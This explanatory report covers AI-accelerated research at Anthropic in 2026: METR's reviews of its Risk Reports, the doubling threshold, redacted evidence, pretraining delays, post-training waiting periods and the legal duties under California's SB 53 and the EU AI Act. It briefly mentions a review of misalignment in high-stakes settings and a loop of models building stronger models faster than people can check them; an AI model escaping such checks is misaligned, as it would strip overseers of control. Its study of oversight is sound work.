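Partial automation became the main issue in the next Risk Report, in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that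 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI progress doubles in speed, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, their combined effect would be a ninefold gain. At double speed, the year's gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

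METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic intended as an early warning.

METR published a larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff over 11 weeks, though METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on a combination of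 benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

People can apply the threshold to these figures and reach different answers. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. Progress would then have been twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic's wording seems to require a doubling by both comparisons. It also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed.

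Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had already been crossed. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As a result, if Anthropic heavily redacts a Risk Report on a model over the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full report and publish comments on it.

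### The redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and show where the redactions mattered, but it said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other AI developers go faster. This fits its argument that the industry is moving too quickly, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason. A House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report, and Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter dated December 4 that mentioned both the danger of acceleration and commercial sensitivity. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

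The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11. Anthropic had already let METR see the evidence in confidence, so it would have to explain why it could not trust a parliamentary committee with the same material, although each extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

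Anthropic's control over reviews has varied. In their October review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know about a veto may soften a criticism before the company sees it, and readers would have no way to tell. The scaling policy gives reviewers more freedom in compulsory reviews. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about Anthropic. But the November redactions show how much a company may consider confidential.

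### The delays of November 2026

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) described several steps to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Alignment means how reliably the model pursues the goals its developers intend. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, but Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

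Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps build a stronger one too quickly for people to check the results.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the steps were in the right direction but did not go far enough. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, it estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if that estimate were ten times too low, the postponement would still be shorter than the six-week delay. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors do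 not have to wait. The estimate measures only time, so the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to prevent a theft or fix a fault in the model.

The waiting period may do more, because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly weaker.

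Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is more scornful. He assumes that models would reach a dangerous level after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one. Häggström wants development to stop altogether. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because they think it will take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The critics' remedy needs governments, so Anthropic could not satisfy them by waiting longer on its own. Still, the figures are a reason to judge Anthropic's delays mainly by what the company does during them.

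### What the law adds

The board can change Anthropic's scaling policy after consulting the trust, and the company can drop the 14-day wait at any time. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, makes some promises of this kind enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

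SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented a change like version 3.0. Requiring companies to keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its scaling policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements, so breaking the voluntary policy does not necessarily break the law. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while Anthropic's scaling policy is about far larger harms, such as threats to human existence.

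The European Union's AI Act applies regardless of what a company has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, companies give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The public may see only summaries. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand documents and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which would help a regulator faced with redactions like Anthropic's.

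Both systems protect whistleblowers. The EU's rules cover employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors every quarter, so Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board are now close to a legal minimum. Employees can sue if the company retaliates. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Engineers on other teams have to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which covers only reports of illegal conduct.
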